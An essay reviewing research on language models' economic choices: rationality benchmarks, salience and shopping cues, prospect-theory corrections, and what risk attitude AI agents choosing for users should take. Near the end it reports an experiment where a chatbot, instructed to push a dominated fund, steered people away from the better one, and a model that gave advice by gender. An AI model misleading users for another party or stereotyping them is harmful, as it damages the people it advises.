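Some tests cover much more than risk, and a model's score depends on the standard its testers chose. The most permissive standard is consistency. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to divide budgets at changing prices, in decisions about risk, time, sharing and food. They checked whether any utility function could fit the answers. For instance, a model that buys one bundle when another is cheaper should not buy the second when the first is cheaper. GPT-3.5 Turbo was more consistent than people, and its choices varied less. Both a very cautious model and a reckless one could earn a perfect score on this test.

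*STEER* sets a right answer for each question, based on 64 elements of rationality that range from arithmetic to auction design. It tested 14 models on 24,500 generated questions covering 49 of these elements, and GPT-4 Turbo was the strongest. Some questions test the axioms, but one group tests risk-neutral choice. For example, one job pays $82,500 and another pays $75,000 with an even chance of a $20,000 bonus. The task is to pick the job with the higher expected salary, so the second is correct, even for someone who would rather have the first. A correct answer shows that a model can calculate for a stated goal, but not that it has that goal. Users can also choose to reward human-like biases, which changes the grade for the same answers.

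*Rationality Check!* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines questionnaires, reasoning problems, tests of bias and games across six domains. A model scores as more rational if it shows less loss aversion. It also scores higher if it agrees with statements about enjoying difficult thought, because one of the questionnaires measures that trait in people. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, a model scores higher for betrayal, but a separate domain gives groups of models higher scores for cooperating when the game is repeated endlessly. Game theory can justify both scoring rules, but a single total score would mix them with personality traits and with attitudes to loss that may be reasonable.

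The tests would treat the same cautious model in very different ways:

| Test | Standard | Score for a consistent, risk-averse model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | Some utility function fits | High |
| Bini and colleagues, 1,000 or 2,000 problem | The sure option both times | High |
| *STEER*, risk-neutral questions | Highest expected value | Low, if it answers by its own preferences |
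| Zhou and colleagues, loss aversion task | Little loss aversion | Depends on whether its caution comes from losses |
| Ge and colleagues | Agreement with an expected-value maximiser | Lower with each cautious choice |

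## Do language models attend to what stands out as people do?

Salience theory concerns what a chooser pays attention to, which is harder to test than what they choose. The closest test on language models uses shopping choices instead of lotteries and draws on two later versions of the theory.

### From lotteries to products

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, applied the 2012 idea to products. A product has a quality *q* and a price *p*, both measured in dollars, and an undistorted consumer values it at *q* − *p*. In the theory, the consumer compares each attribute with its average among the products on offer, and gives more weight to the one that stands out:

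value = (2*q* − 2δ*p*) / (1 + δ) if quality stands out

value = (2δ*q* − 2*p*) / (1 + δ) if price stands out

With δ = 0.7, the attribute that stands out has a weight of 1.18 and the other 0.82.

In their example, a shop sells an Australian shiraz for $10 and a French syrah for $20, and a restaurant sells the same wines for $50 and $60. Suppose a customer thinks the shiraz is worth $20 and the syrah $30, and has decided to buy one of them. If salience didn't distort the choice, the customer would be indifferent between the wines in both places, because the syrah is worth $10 more and costs $10 more.

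| | Shop | Restaurant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prices of the shiraz and the syrah | $10 and $20 | $50 and $60 |
| What stands out | Price | Quality |
| Value of the shiraz | 4.7 | −17.6 |
| Value of the syrah | 1.2 | −14.1 |
| Choice | Shiraz | Syrah |

In the shop, the syrah is 50 percent better but costs twice as much. In the restaurant it costs only 20 percent more.

Adding a third product changes the averages, so it can change the choice between the first two. Most people choose a $20 toaster over a somewhat better one for $30, but many switch to the $30 one when a slightly better one for $50 is added. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports strong signs of a similar effect in GPT-4, which favoured whichever of three job candidates had the most balanced qualifications. The 2013 theory could explain this, but so could a simple habit of picking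 the middle option.

### From contrast to category

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Theory of Reasoning and Choice*, add an earlier step. The chooser first decides what kind of problem they face by matching it to problems they have solved before, and the category they pick then directs their attention. A plain jar of jam on a supermarket shelf resembles past occasions of buying, when price mattered most. The same jam in a fancy jar on a wooden tasting board resembles occasions of eating, when quality did. Its value is

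α*q* − η*p* if the chooser sees the problem as buying

*q* − αη*p* if they see it as consuming

where η converts dollars into utility and α, between 0 and 1, is the attention left for the less important attribute. Suppose *q* is 10, η*p* is 8 and α is 0.5. With full attention to both attributes the jam is worth 2. A person who sees the problem as buying values it at −3 and leaves it, while one who sees it as consuming values it at 6.

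People also return to the categories they have used most. Someone who was poor for years has often had to think about price, so the theory predicts that they will stay sensitive to prices after their income rises. A feature that contrasts sharply can still push the chooser into another category. If the news covers a few contaminated jars, shoppers start to think about eating the jam rather than about its price, so a price cut does little to get them to buy it again.

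The theory therefore predicts that, in a context that suggests a treat, people will choose the better product more often and become less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality.

### Treats and routine purchases

Johnathan Sun, Andrei Shleifer and Yonatan Belinkov tested both predictions on 12 language models in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, published in September 2026. Shleifer co-developed salience theory. The models include GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and seven smaller models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families.

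The benchmark has about 140,000 questions on 100 products, from dish soap to fishing reels. Each question offers a standard and a premium version and ends by asking which one the shopper should choose. Before the options comes a sentence about the shopper's situation:

| Cue | Suggests a treat | Suggests a routine purchase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason for shopping | Curiosity, or a possible upgrade | Replacing a worn-out item |
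| Shop | A specialist's page with staff picks | A comparison page sorted by price |
| Payment | A gift card | A current account |
| Justification | A small reward after a demanding project | An ordinary purchase |
| Focus | What using the product will be like | Completing the purchase and comparing trade-offs |

Every model chose the premium product more often after treat cues than after routine ones, on average more than twice as often. The justification cue had the largest effect, raising the premium share by 248 percent, and the payment cue had the smallest, at 36 percent. When the shopper said only that they needed the product, the models' choices were much closer to those they made after treat cues than after routine ones, so most of the gap came from routine cues making models less likely to choose the premium product.

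Some of this may be good advice. The researchers say that their cues never mention price or quality, but in one routine cue the shopper asks for a replacement "without overpaying", and another cue describes price filters. A model that then suggests the cheaper product is using what the shopper told it. The payment cue is a cleaner test, because the shopper keeps any unspent money either way, so they have no more reason to spend a gift card than a bank balance.

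### The same choices from different mechanisms

A shift towards the premium product does not show that attention has shifted. Consider two hypothetical shoppers. After a treat cue, one cares half as much about price, while the other cares about it as much as before but adds a fixed bonus to anything premium, perhaps because people who mention treats usually buy the better product. These are the percentages of occasions on which they choose the premium product:

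| | Routine cue, original price | Treat cue, original price | Routine cue, premium price doubled | Treat cue, premium price doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cares less about price | 30% | 70% | 10% | 54% |
| Adds a fixed bonus | 30% | 70% | 10% | 37% |

At the original price nobody could tell them apart. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov therefore varied the premium product's price in one set of questions and its described quality in another, and fitted this regression to each:

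log-odds of choosing premium = β₁*T* + β₂ log *r* + β₃*T* log *r* + controls

*T* is 1 for a treat cue and 0 for a routine one. In the price questions, *r* is the factor by which the premium price rises, and in the quality questions it is the ratio of the two products' quality scores. The controls cover the pair of products, the type of cue and the order of the options. β₁ measures how far a treat cue shifts the choice, β₂ measures sensitivity to price or quality after a routine cue, and β₃ measures how a treat cue changes that sensitivity. Both hypothetical shoppers have a β₁ of 1.7 and a β₂ of −2, but β₃ is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The theory predicts a positive β₃ for both price and quality, which means that a treat cue weakens the negative response to price and strengthens the positive response to quality.

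The regression needs the probabilities behind each answer, which GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash do not expose. That left ten models and five cues, or 50 combinations:

| Change in sensitivity after treat cues | Share of combinations |
| --- | --- |
| Both price and quality as predicted | 26% |
| Only one as predicted | 62% |
| Neither as predicted | 12% |

If each change had gone up or down at random, both changes would have matched the prediction in 25 percent of the combinations. Of the 100 individual changes, 57 went in the predicted direction. No model matched the prediction for all five cues, and no cue produced the predicted pattern in all ten models.

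Matching on both sensitivities is a slightly stricter test than the theory requires. The trade-off depends on the weight on quality relative to the weight on price, and a cue that made a model less decisive would lower both sensitivities. If price sensitivity fell by 40 percent and quality sensitivity by 10 percent, the model would accept a higher price for better quality, as predicted, but would count as matching on only one sensitivity. Some of the 62 percent may be cases like this.

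Neither hypothetical shopper describes these models well. All ten were less likely to choose the premium product as its price rose and more likely as its quality rose, so they were not choosing at random. They also behaved as if they sorted problems into categories. When the researchers placed eight other shopping situations before a question with no cue, the seven Gemma and Qwen models chose the premium product 49 percent of the time if all eight were routine and 74 percent if all eight were treats. Cues had less effect when the products were plainly functional, such as measuring tape, or plainly indulgent. Cues also changed the log-odds less when a model already had a firm preference, whereas a fixed bonus would change the log-odds by the same amount every time.

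Raising prices also reveals differences in the effect of sales claims that choices at equal prices don't show. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave language models pairs of matched headphones or coffee machines and added a short claim, such as an expert's recommendation, to one of the two. At equal prices, the models chose the product with the claim at least 95 percent of the time in each of six versions of the test, so the effect looked equally strong in all six. The researchers then raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. The premium required ranged from 1.6 percent to 21.4 percent across the six versions.

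Researchers can also examine a mechanism by changing the problem so that different mechanisms give different answers. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* did this with the St. Petersburg game, whose expected value is infinite. At one of two randomness settings, the median bid among 28 models was $10, similar to what people bid. The study then limited the game to 20 tosses, which removes the largest prizes and can only make the game worse for the player. A person should bid the same or less, but 26 of the 28 models now bid the game's new expected value, $21. Their caution in the original game had depended on the lack of a finite expected value to calculate.

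### Does longer reasoning help?

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov found no trend toward lower sensitivity to context in models with more capacity. Such a trend would be expected if context affects people because their attention is limited. The two larger Qwen 3 models responded less to cues than the two smaller ones, but the largest Gemma 3 model responded about three times as much as the smallest. Letting the four Qwen 3 models reason before answering did not reduce the effect of cues on their choices, and significantly increased it for two of them.

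Yet reasoning models choose between lotteries almost as an expected-value maximiser would. Tak and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, one of the four Qwen models in the shopping test. With reasoning switched on, it changed from the sure sum to the gamble almost exactly when the gamble's expected value exceeded that sum.

The difference may be that a lottery has an answer the model can calculate. Nothing in a shopping question determines how many dollars an extra ball bearing in a fishing reel is worth, so there is no correct answer for more reasoning to reach. The St. Petersburg bids fit this explanation, as does Payne's finding that the effect of a story disappeared when only the mathematics remained. *More or Less Wrong* (2025), a benchmark of comparison problems with correct answers, reports that free-form reasoning sharply reduced the errors caused by wording.

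Reasoning helps much less on questions of judgment. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested matched reasoning and non-reasoning models from four families on 30 decision scenarios, covering framing, loss aversion and four other biases. The reasoning model was not less biased in any family, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce any model's bias. Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their choices between investments, where the right balance of risk and return is a matter of taste. Three models became more biased towards an option because of its place in the list, and the fourth model's bias reversed direction and became stronger.

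Context can still change a model's choice even when the answer can be calculated. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to feel fear, it almost never gambled, even when the gamble had a much higher expected value. The model could still do the arithmetic, but the prompt gave it a reason to choose differently. Similarly, in the shopping results, reasoning produced the predicted changes in both sensitivities in all four Qwen models only for the cue that tells the model what the shopper is focusing on. Reasoning may therefore make models better at doing whatever the prompt seems to require, whether that is calculating an answer or adopting a mood.

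A direct test would keep the cues but tell the model what the extra quality is worth to the shopper in dollars. If reasoning then removed the cues' effect, the likely explanation would be that the model could calculate the answer. The existing comparisons use different prompts and measures, and mostly different models.

### The untested part of salience theory

The shopping test has no matched human group. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov take the human pattern from the theory and from earlier studies, such as one in which people were less sensitive to the price of goods they bought for pleasure. We therefore don't know how many of these five cues would change both sensitivities in people who answered the same questions. The results show that the models depart from the theory's account of people, but a direct comparison would be stronger evidence that they differ from people themselves.

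The test also examines the 2026 theory's categories, not the contrast between options that drives the 2012 and 2013 versions. To test contrast, a researcher could raise both prices by the same amount, as the restaurant does with its wine, and see whether the language model moves towards the better product. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) assume that it would not in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*. In their market, people compare products as in the 2013 theory, while an AI agent selects the product with the highest undistorted value.

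Experiments give reason to doubt that AI agents weigh attributes evenly. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports more than 80,000 shopping trials with 17 models. For 14 of the models, a higher customer rating raised a product's chance of selection by 30 to 80 percentage points, far more than comparable effects in people. These models may respond excessively to whatever stands out, or they may just treat ratings as highly informative.

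For lotteries, the most direct test would be the common-state form of the Allais pair, where one draw decides both options. No published study appears to have given it to language models. The test would be most useful if it used new payoffs, had the same number of columns in both displays, and was given to a model that reliably shows the usual reversal in the ordinary wording.

Bordalo and colleagues' 2026 theory predicts that people become more cautious when a lottery's description adds "and 0 otherwise" to the prize and its probability, although the lottery is the same. A tester could run an even simpler test by adding only those words and checking whether a model's choices change too.

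## Which standard should apply to someone, or something, that chooses for others?

Advisers, health services and AI agents often choose for people whose own choices depart from expected utility. Suppose a client with $1,000 can take an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and chooses as prospect theory's 1992 estimates predict. The client refuses the gamble if the adviser describes it as a possible win or loss. But if the adviser describes it as an even chance of ending up with $1,200 or $900 instead of $1,000, and the client counts these totals as gains from zero, the gamble seems as good as a sure $1,025 and the client accepts.

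What the adviser should do with these two answers depends on the aim:

| Aim | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Maximise expected value | Take the gamble |
| Satisfy the client's preferences after removing the departures | Take the gamble |
| Follow the client's choices only where they agree | No recommendation |
| Adopt the client's own attitude to risk | Refuse, if the client stands by their dislike of losses |
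| Predict the client | Refusal under one description, acceptance under the other |

### Correcting the answers

The case for removing departures from expected utility comes largely from medicine. Analysts who compare treatments need a number for how good it is to live in a given state of health, where death is 0 and full health is 1. They can ask a patient to imagine a treatment that either restores full health or kills, and to name the chance of success that would make it as good as staying ill. For an expected-utility maximiser, that chance equals the utility of living with the illness. But other questions that should give the same number tend to give a lower one.

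Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, keep expected utility as the guide to decisions but not as a description of how people answer. They use prospect theory to work back from the answer to the utility. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, give the formula for this question:

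utility = *w*⁺(*p*) / (*w*⁺(*p*) + λ*w*⁻(1 − *p*))

The patient's present health is the reference point, so full health is a gain and death a loss. Suppose a patient names an 85 percent chance of full health. With the 1992 estimates, full health has a weight of 0.654 and death a weight of 0.217, so the utility is 0.654 / (0.654 + 2.25 × 0.217) ≈ 0.57 instead of 0.85.

The same patient might then say how many years of illness would be as good as an 85 percent chance of 20 healthy years. If each year counts equally and death is now the reference point, prospect theory predicts an answer of 22.8 years. Under expected utility, that answer implies a utility of 0.74, which conflicts with the earlier 0.85. The correction gives 0.57 for both answers. In the 2001 experiment, the corrections removed the discrepancy between the two methods.

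The choice of number can decide the treatment. An operation that cures 70 percent of patients and kills the rest is worth 0.70, which is less than 0.85 but more than 0.57. The corrected analysis therefore recommends an operation that the patient would refuse if asked directly.

The recommendation depends heavily on other people's median estimates. If this patient's loss aversion coefficient were 0.8 instead of 2.25, the same answer would imply a utility of 0.79, and the analyst would advise against the operation. Such a patient would not be unusual, since about half the Americans in Chapman and colleagues' survey gave losses less weight than gains. Bleichrodt and colleagues propose the correction only when an analyst cannot work through the biases with the person.

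Analysts may be able to avoid the problem by asking people to compare two risky options. In the 2005 experiment, 65 economics students in Murcia answered five types of question about health. Prospect theory improved on expected utility when one option was certain, but not when both were risky. So an analyst could ask what chance of 20 healthy years would be as good as a 35 percent chance of 20 years of illness, with death otherwise in both cases. An answer of 20 percent gives the years of illness a utility of 0.20/0.35, or 0.57, without any correction.

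### Is there a consistent chooser underneath?

Correcting a person's answers assumes that the person has consistent preferences which the answers distort. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden challenged this assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argued that economists who "purify" preferences picture a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell.

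In an example from Infante and colleagues, a man called Joe takes cake in a cafeteria if the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit if the fruit is. To find Joe's true preference, an economist might ask what he would take with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues imagine someone who has all of these and otherwise feels as Joe does. That person may still want cake more when it is the first thing they see, without holding a false belief or making an error of logic. Correcting Joe's mistakes therefore would not necessarily give him the same preference in every context.

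Probability weighting raises the same difficulty. An analyst who corrects the patient's weight of 0.217 for a 15 percent chance of death has already assumed that expected utility is the right standard. Leaving the answer at 0.85 also relies on a theory of how the patient answered.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that correcting mistakes doesn't require belief in an inner agent. Preferences can be evidence of what is good for people, and they are better evidence once known errors are removed. This answers the charge about psychology, but the analyst must still say what is good for the patient apart from what the patient prefers.

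The economist Douglas Bernheim defends behavioural welfare economics in another way. He and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 that one option is better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available, leaving aside choices where they misunderstood the options. The client in the opening example needs a possible gain of at least $274 to accept the gamble when it is described as a win or a loss, but only about $140 when it is described in totals. The actual gain is $200, so the client refuses under the first description and accepts under the second. The adviser therefore can't use this rule to recommend either option unless they can show that one description misled the client.

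Sugden prefers to judge economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whether or not people choose consistently among them. On that view, the adviser should offer the gamble and let the client decide. An AI agent that trades while its user is asleep can't easily leave the decision to the user, because not trading is also a choice.

### Representatives and tools

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) offers two models for deciding what attitude to risk an AI agent should have. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's attitude. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to produce good results, and its developers set its attitude or closely restrict it. Copying makes most sense for an assistant that arranges meetings in someone's name, since other people will take its decisions as the user's own.

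They also borrow three views from the philosopher Johanna Thoma about choosing for someone else:

- Permissive: the chooser may use any reasonable attitude to risk, including their own.
- Required: some outside standard fixes the attitude. It could be maximising expected value, or Lara Buchak's rule of using the most cautious reasonable attitude when the person's own is unknown.
- Deferential: the chooser should adopt the person's attitude as far as possible.

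The answer depends largely on whether people value their attitude to risk for itself or only as a way of getting other things. Suppose a financial adviser secretly stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a wild bet and wins. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that the client has lost nothing they value if caution was only a means to more money, but has lost something if they mind the risk itself. They think that treating caution as a means favours the permissive or required view, while treating it as valuable in itself favours deference.

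Caution looks less necessary in the example than it is, because the bet has already paid off. Before the draw, the adviser replaced prospects the client liked with ones they disliked, which was bad for the client's aims as the client saw them. Buchak also treats an attitude to risk as a way of pursuing one's aims, but leaves each person free to set their own. An adviser who overrides a client's caution therefore needs a reason to think the client's strategy is poor.

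Suppose a client saving for retirement can either earn a sure 2 percent each year or take an even chance of gaining 20 percent or losing 8 percent. A client whose preferences match the 1992 estimates for prospect theory, and who judges each year separately, takes the sure return. After 30 years, $1,000 has grown to about $1,810. Taking the risk every year would beat that in about 90 percent of cases and typically leave about $4,400. The same client would choose the risk if the adviser described only the possible totals after 30 years. The adviser cannot defer to the client until someone decides which of these two preferences to follow.

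The $200 gamble has a similar gap. The client refuses it because of loss aversion. They also underweight the better outcome, but their answer about the totals shows that this effect is too mild to make them refuse. A faithful representative should refuse too if a $100 loss would upset the client for days, but should accept if the client stops minding the loss once they see both descriptions. The representative has to ask to find out which is true.

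Deference also has limits. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should not copy an owner who likes to drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit. Copying a person's attitude to risk is also difficult, because different ways of measuring it give inconsistent results. Mikaelson and colleagues say that agents should have whatever attitudes best fulfil their users' goals, which could support either model. Most of the newest AI models they tested are close to risk neutral, so without adjustment they would probably take the $200 gamble for a client who would refuse it.

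### Copying people, departures included

A government's forecast of how savers will respond to a new pension rule would be less accurate if it corrected for their departures from the rational standard. An adviser who rejects loss aversion as a guide still has to predict it, because a client who will sell in a panic after the first bad year may do better in a steadier fund.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested whether language models can make such forecasts. They used 9,831 choices between gambles that at least 15 people each had answered. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, predicted what a participant would choose. When the models reasoned step by step, their predictions followed expected value much more closely than people's choices did:

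| | Correlation with choosing the higher expected value |
| --- | --- |
| People's actual choices | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B's predictions | 0.57 |
| Claude 3 Opus's predictions | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o's predictions | 0.94 |

The best correlation between any model's predictions and people's actual choices was 0.64. Part of the shortfall comes from the method, because a model reasoning step by step gave one answer per problem, while the human figure was a percentage. But the models' errors also leaned towards expected value. GPT-4o came closer to the human choices when Liu and colleagues asked it to predict what monkeys would do.

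Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions followed expected value less closely but were still poor. GPT-4 Turbo's answers best fit a mixture in which it sometimes treated people as rational and sometimes ignored the probabilities.

People make a similar mistake about each other. In a second task, participants and models saw someone choose among sets of objects and inferred what that person liked. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with the participants', because both were based on the assumption that the person had chosen rationally. A simulated person can therefore look convincing to human judges and still choose differently from real people, so simulations have to be checked against recorded choices.

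Training on such records improves a model's predictions of human choices. In a 2025 Nature paper, Marcel Binz and colleagues described Centaur, a Llama model they had trained further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did. So a model need not keep predicting by default that people will choose rationally, but a developer who wants accurate forecasts has to train for them. Predicting departures from rationality well does not make a model a good adviser, because it has been trained to predict what people choose, not which of their choices they would defend.

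### A value function used in training

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, sounds like a way to make a model choose as prospect theory says. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced it in 2024 as a method for training language models on answers that people have marked as good or bad. For each answer, the method calculates

*r* = log(probability of the answer under the new model / probability under the original model)

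and compares it with a reference point *z*, the average amount by which the new model has moved away from the original. The value is

λ_D σ(β(*r* − *z*)) for a good answer

λ_U σ(β(*z* − *r*)) for a bad answer

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, β sets how quickly it flattens, and the two λs set how much good and bad answers count. Training adjusts the model to raise the total value. Take a good answer with β and λ_D at 1 and *z* at 0. Raising *r* from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the value, from 1 to 2 adds 0.15, and from 2 to 3 only 0.07. This is the diminishing sensitivity of prospect theory's value function, and it keeps training from spending its effort on answers the model has already learned.

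In KTO, gains and losses are changes in the probability of an answer, not payoffs the model expects to receive. If people mark every answer that picks the lottery with the higher expected value as good, and every other answer as bad, KTO pushes the model towards maximising expected value. The curve affects only how much each example changes the model. KTO also leaves out probability weighting, which produces the Allais reversal, and its default settings count good and bad answers equally. To train a model that chooses like the 1992 subjects, a developer would have to mark those subjects' choices as good, and could then use KTO or many other methods.

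### What happens when people take the advice

Financial advice from current models follows economic theory more than people's habits. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) found that people who followed GPT-5.2's advice would hold more diversified stock funds, reduce their share of stocks as they aged and keep larger savings buffers. Men and women also received different advice. Two thirds of the difference in recommended stock holdings came from what they wrote, and one third from gender labels on otherwise identical prompts. In that third, the model inferred a person's needs from their gender, which neither deference nor a fixed standard supports.

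Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied what investors did with such advice. A wealth management platform for American investors added an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024, and its records link each conversation to later trades. Investors started using the assistant at different times, so Baldinger could compare changes among those who had adopted it with changes among those who had not yet. Adoption raised investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. It also reduced the expected return investors gave up through poor diversification by 0.43 percentage points a year, or $430 on a portfolio of $100,000. For the less diversified portfolios, the reduction was 1.01 points.

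People who start using an assistant may already be planning to change how they invest, so a change to the assistant's instructions gives a useful second test. *Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the platform told its assistant to recommend specific investments in December 2025, then withdrew the instruction in January. The share of answers that explicitly recommended buying rose from 18 to 33 percent, then fell to 6 percent. The share of purchases that went into funds also rose by 8 percentage points, then fell by the same amount. Investors did not choose when the instructions changed, though the end of the year can affect trading for other reasons.

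The study measures the gain at a given level of risk, so its results support diversification without settling how much risk anyone should take. A cautious investor and a bold one can both want a higher expected return for the same risk. This measure doesn't show whether the assistant respected each person's attitude to risk, and one result on that point is discouraging. Advice that drew on an investor's actual holdings was more persuasive, but Gupta reports that using information about their preferences had no detectable effect. A single fund received 54 percent of the recommendations.

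Language models can take account of a client's stated attitude to risk. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, asked 32 models to advise 64 hypothetical investors and found that the recommended exposure to risk generally suited the investor. But *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) gave GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 the same 1,000 investor profiles, and the models differed significantly in how much risk they recommended. A client who wants an adviser to follow their own attitude to risk may therefore be advised to take more or less risk depending on which app they use.

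Users also steer the advice they get. In *The double-edged mind*, Damm, Bauer and colleagues gave each of 374 participants a chatbot, a search engine or neither. The chatbot made people more willing to invest in the stock market, but also strengthened their tendency to seek confirmation of what they already believed. An agent that defers to what its user says in such a conversation may be acting on a passing hope rather than a settled attitude to risk.

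An adviser may serve someone other than the person being advised. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund paid more in every possible outcome. When the experimenters told a chatbot to promote the worse fund, the share of people who chose the better one fell from 64 to 34 percent, and telling participants about the bank's financial interest made no difference. Dominance alone is enough reason to prefer the better fund, so an adviser can know that this advice was bad without settling any dispute about attitudes to risk.
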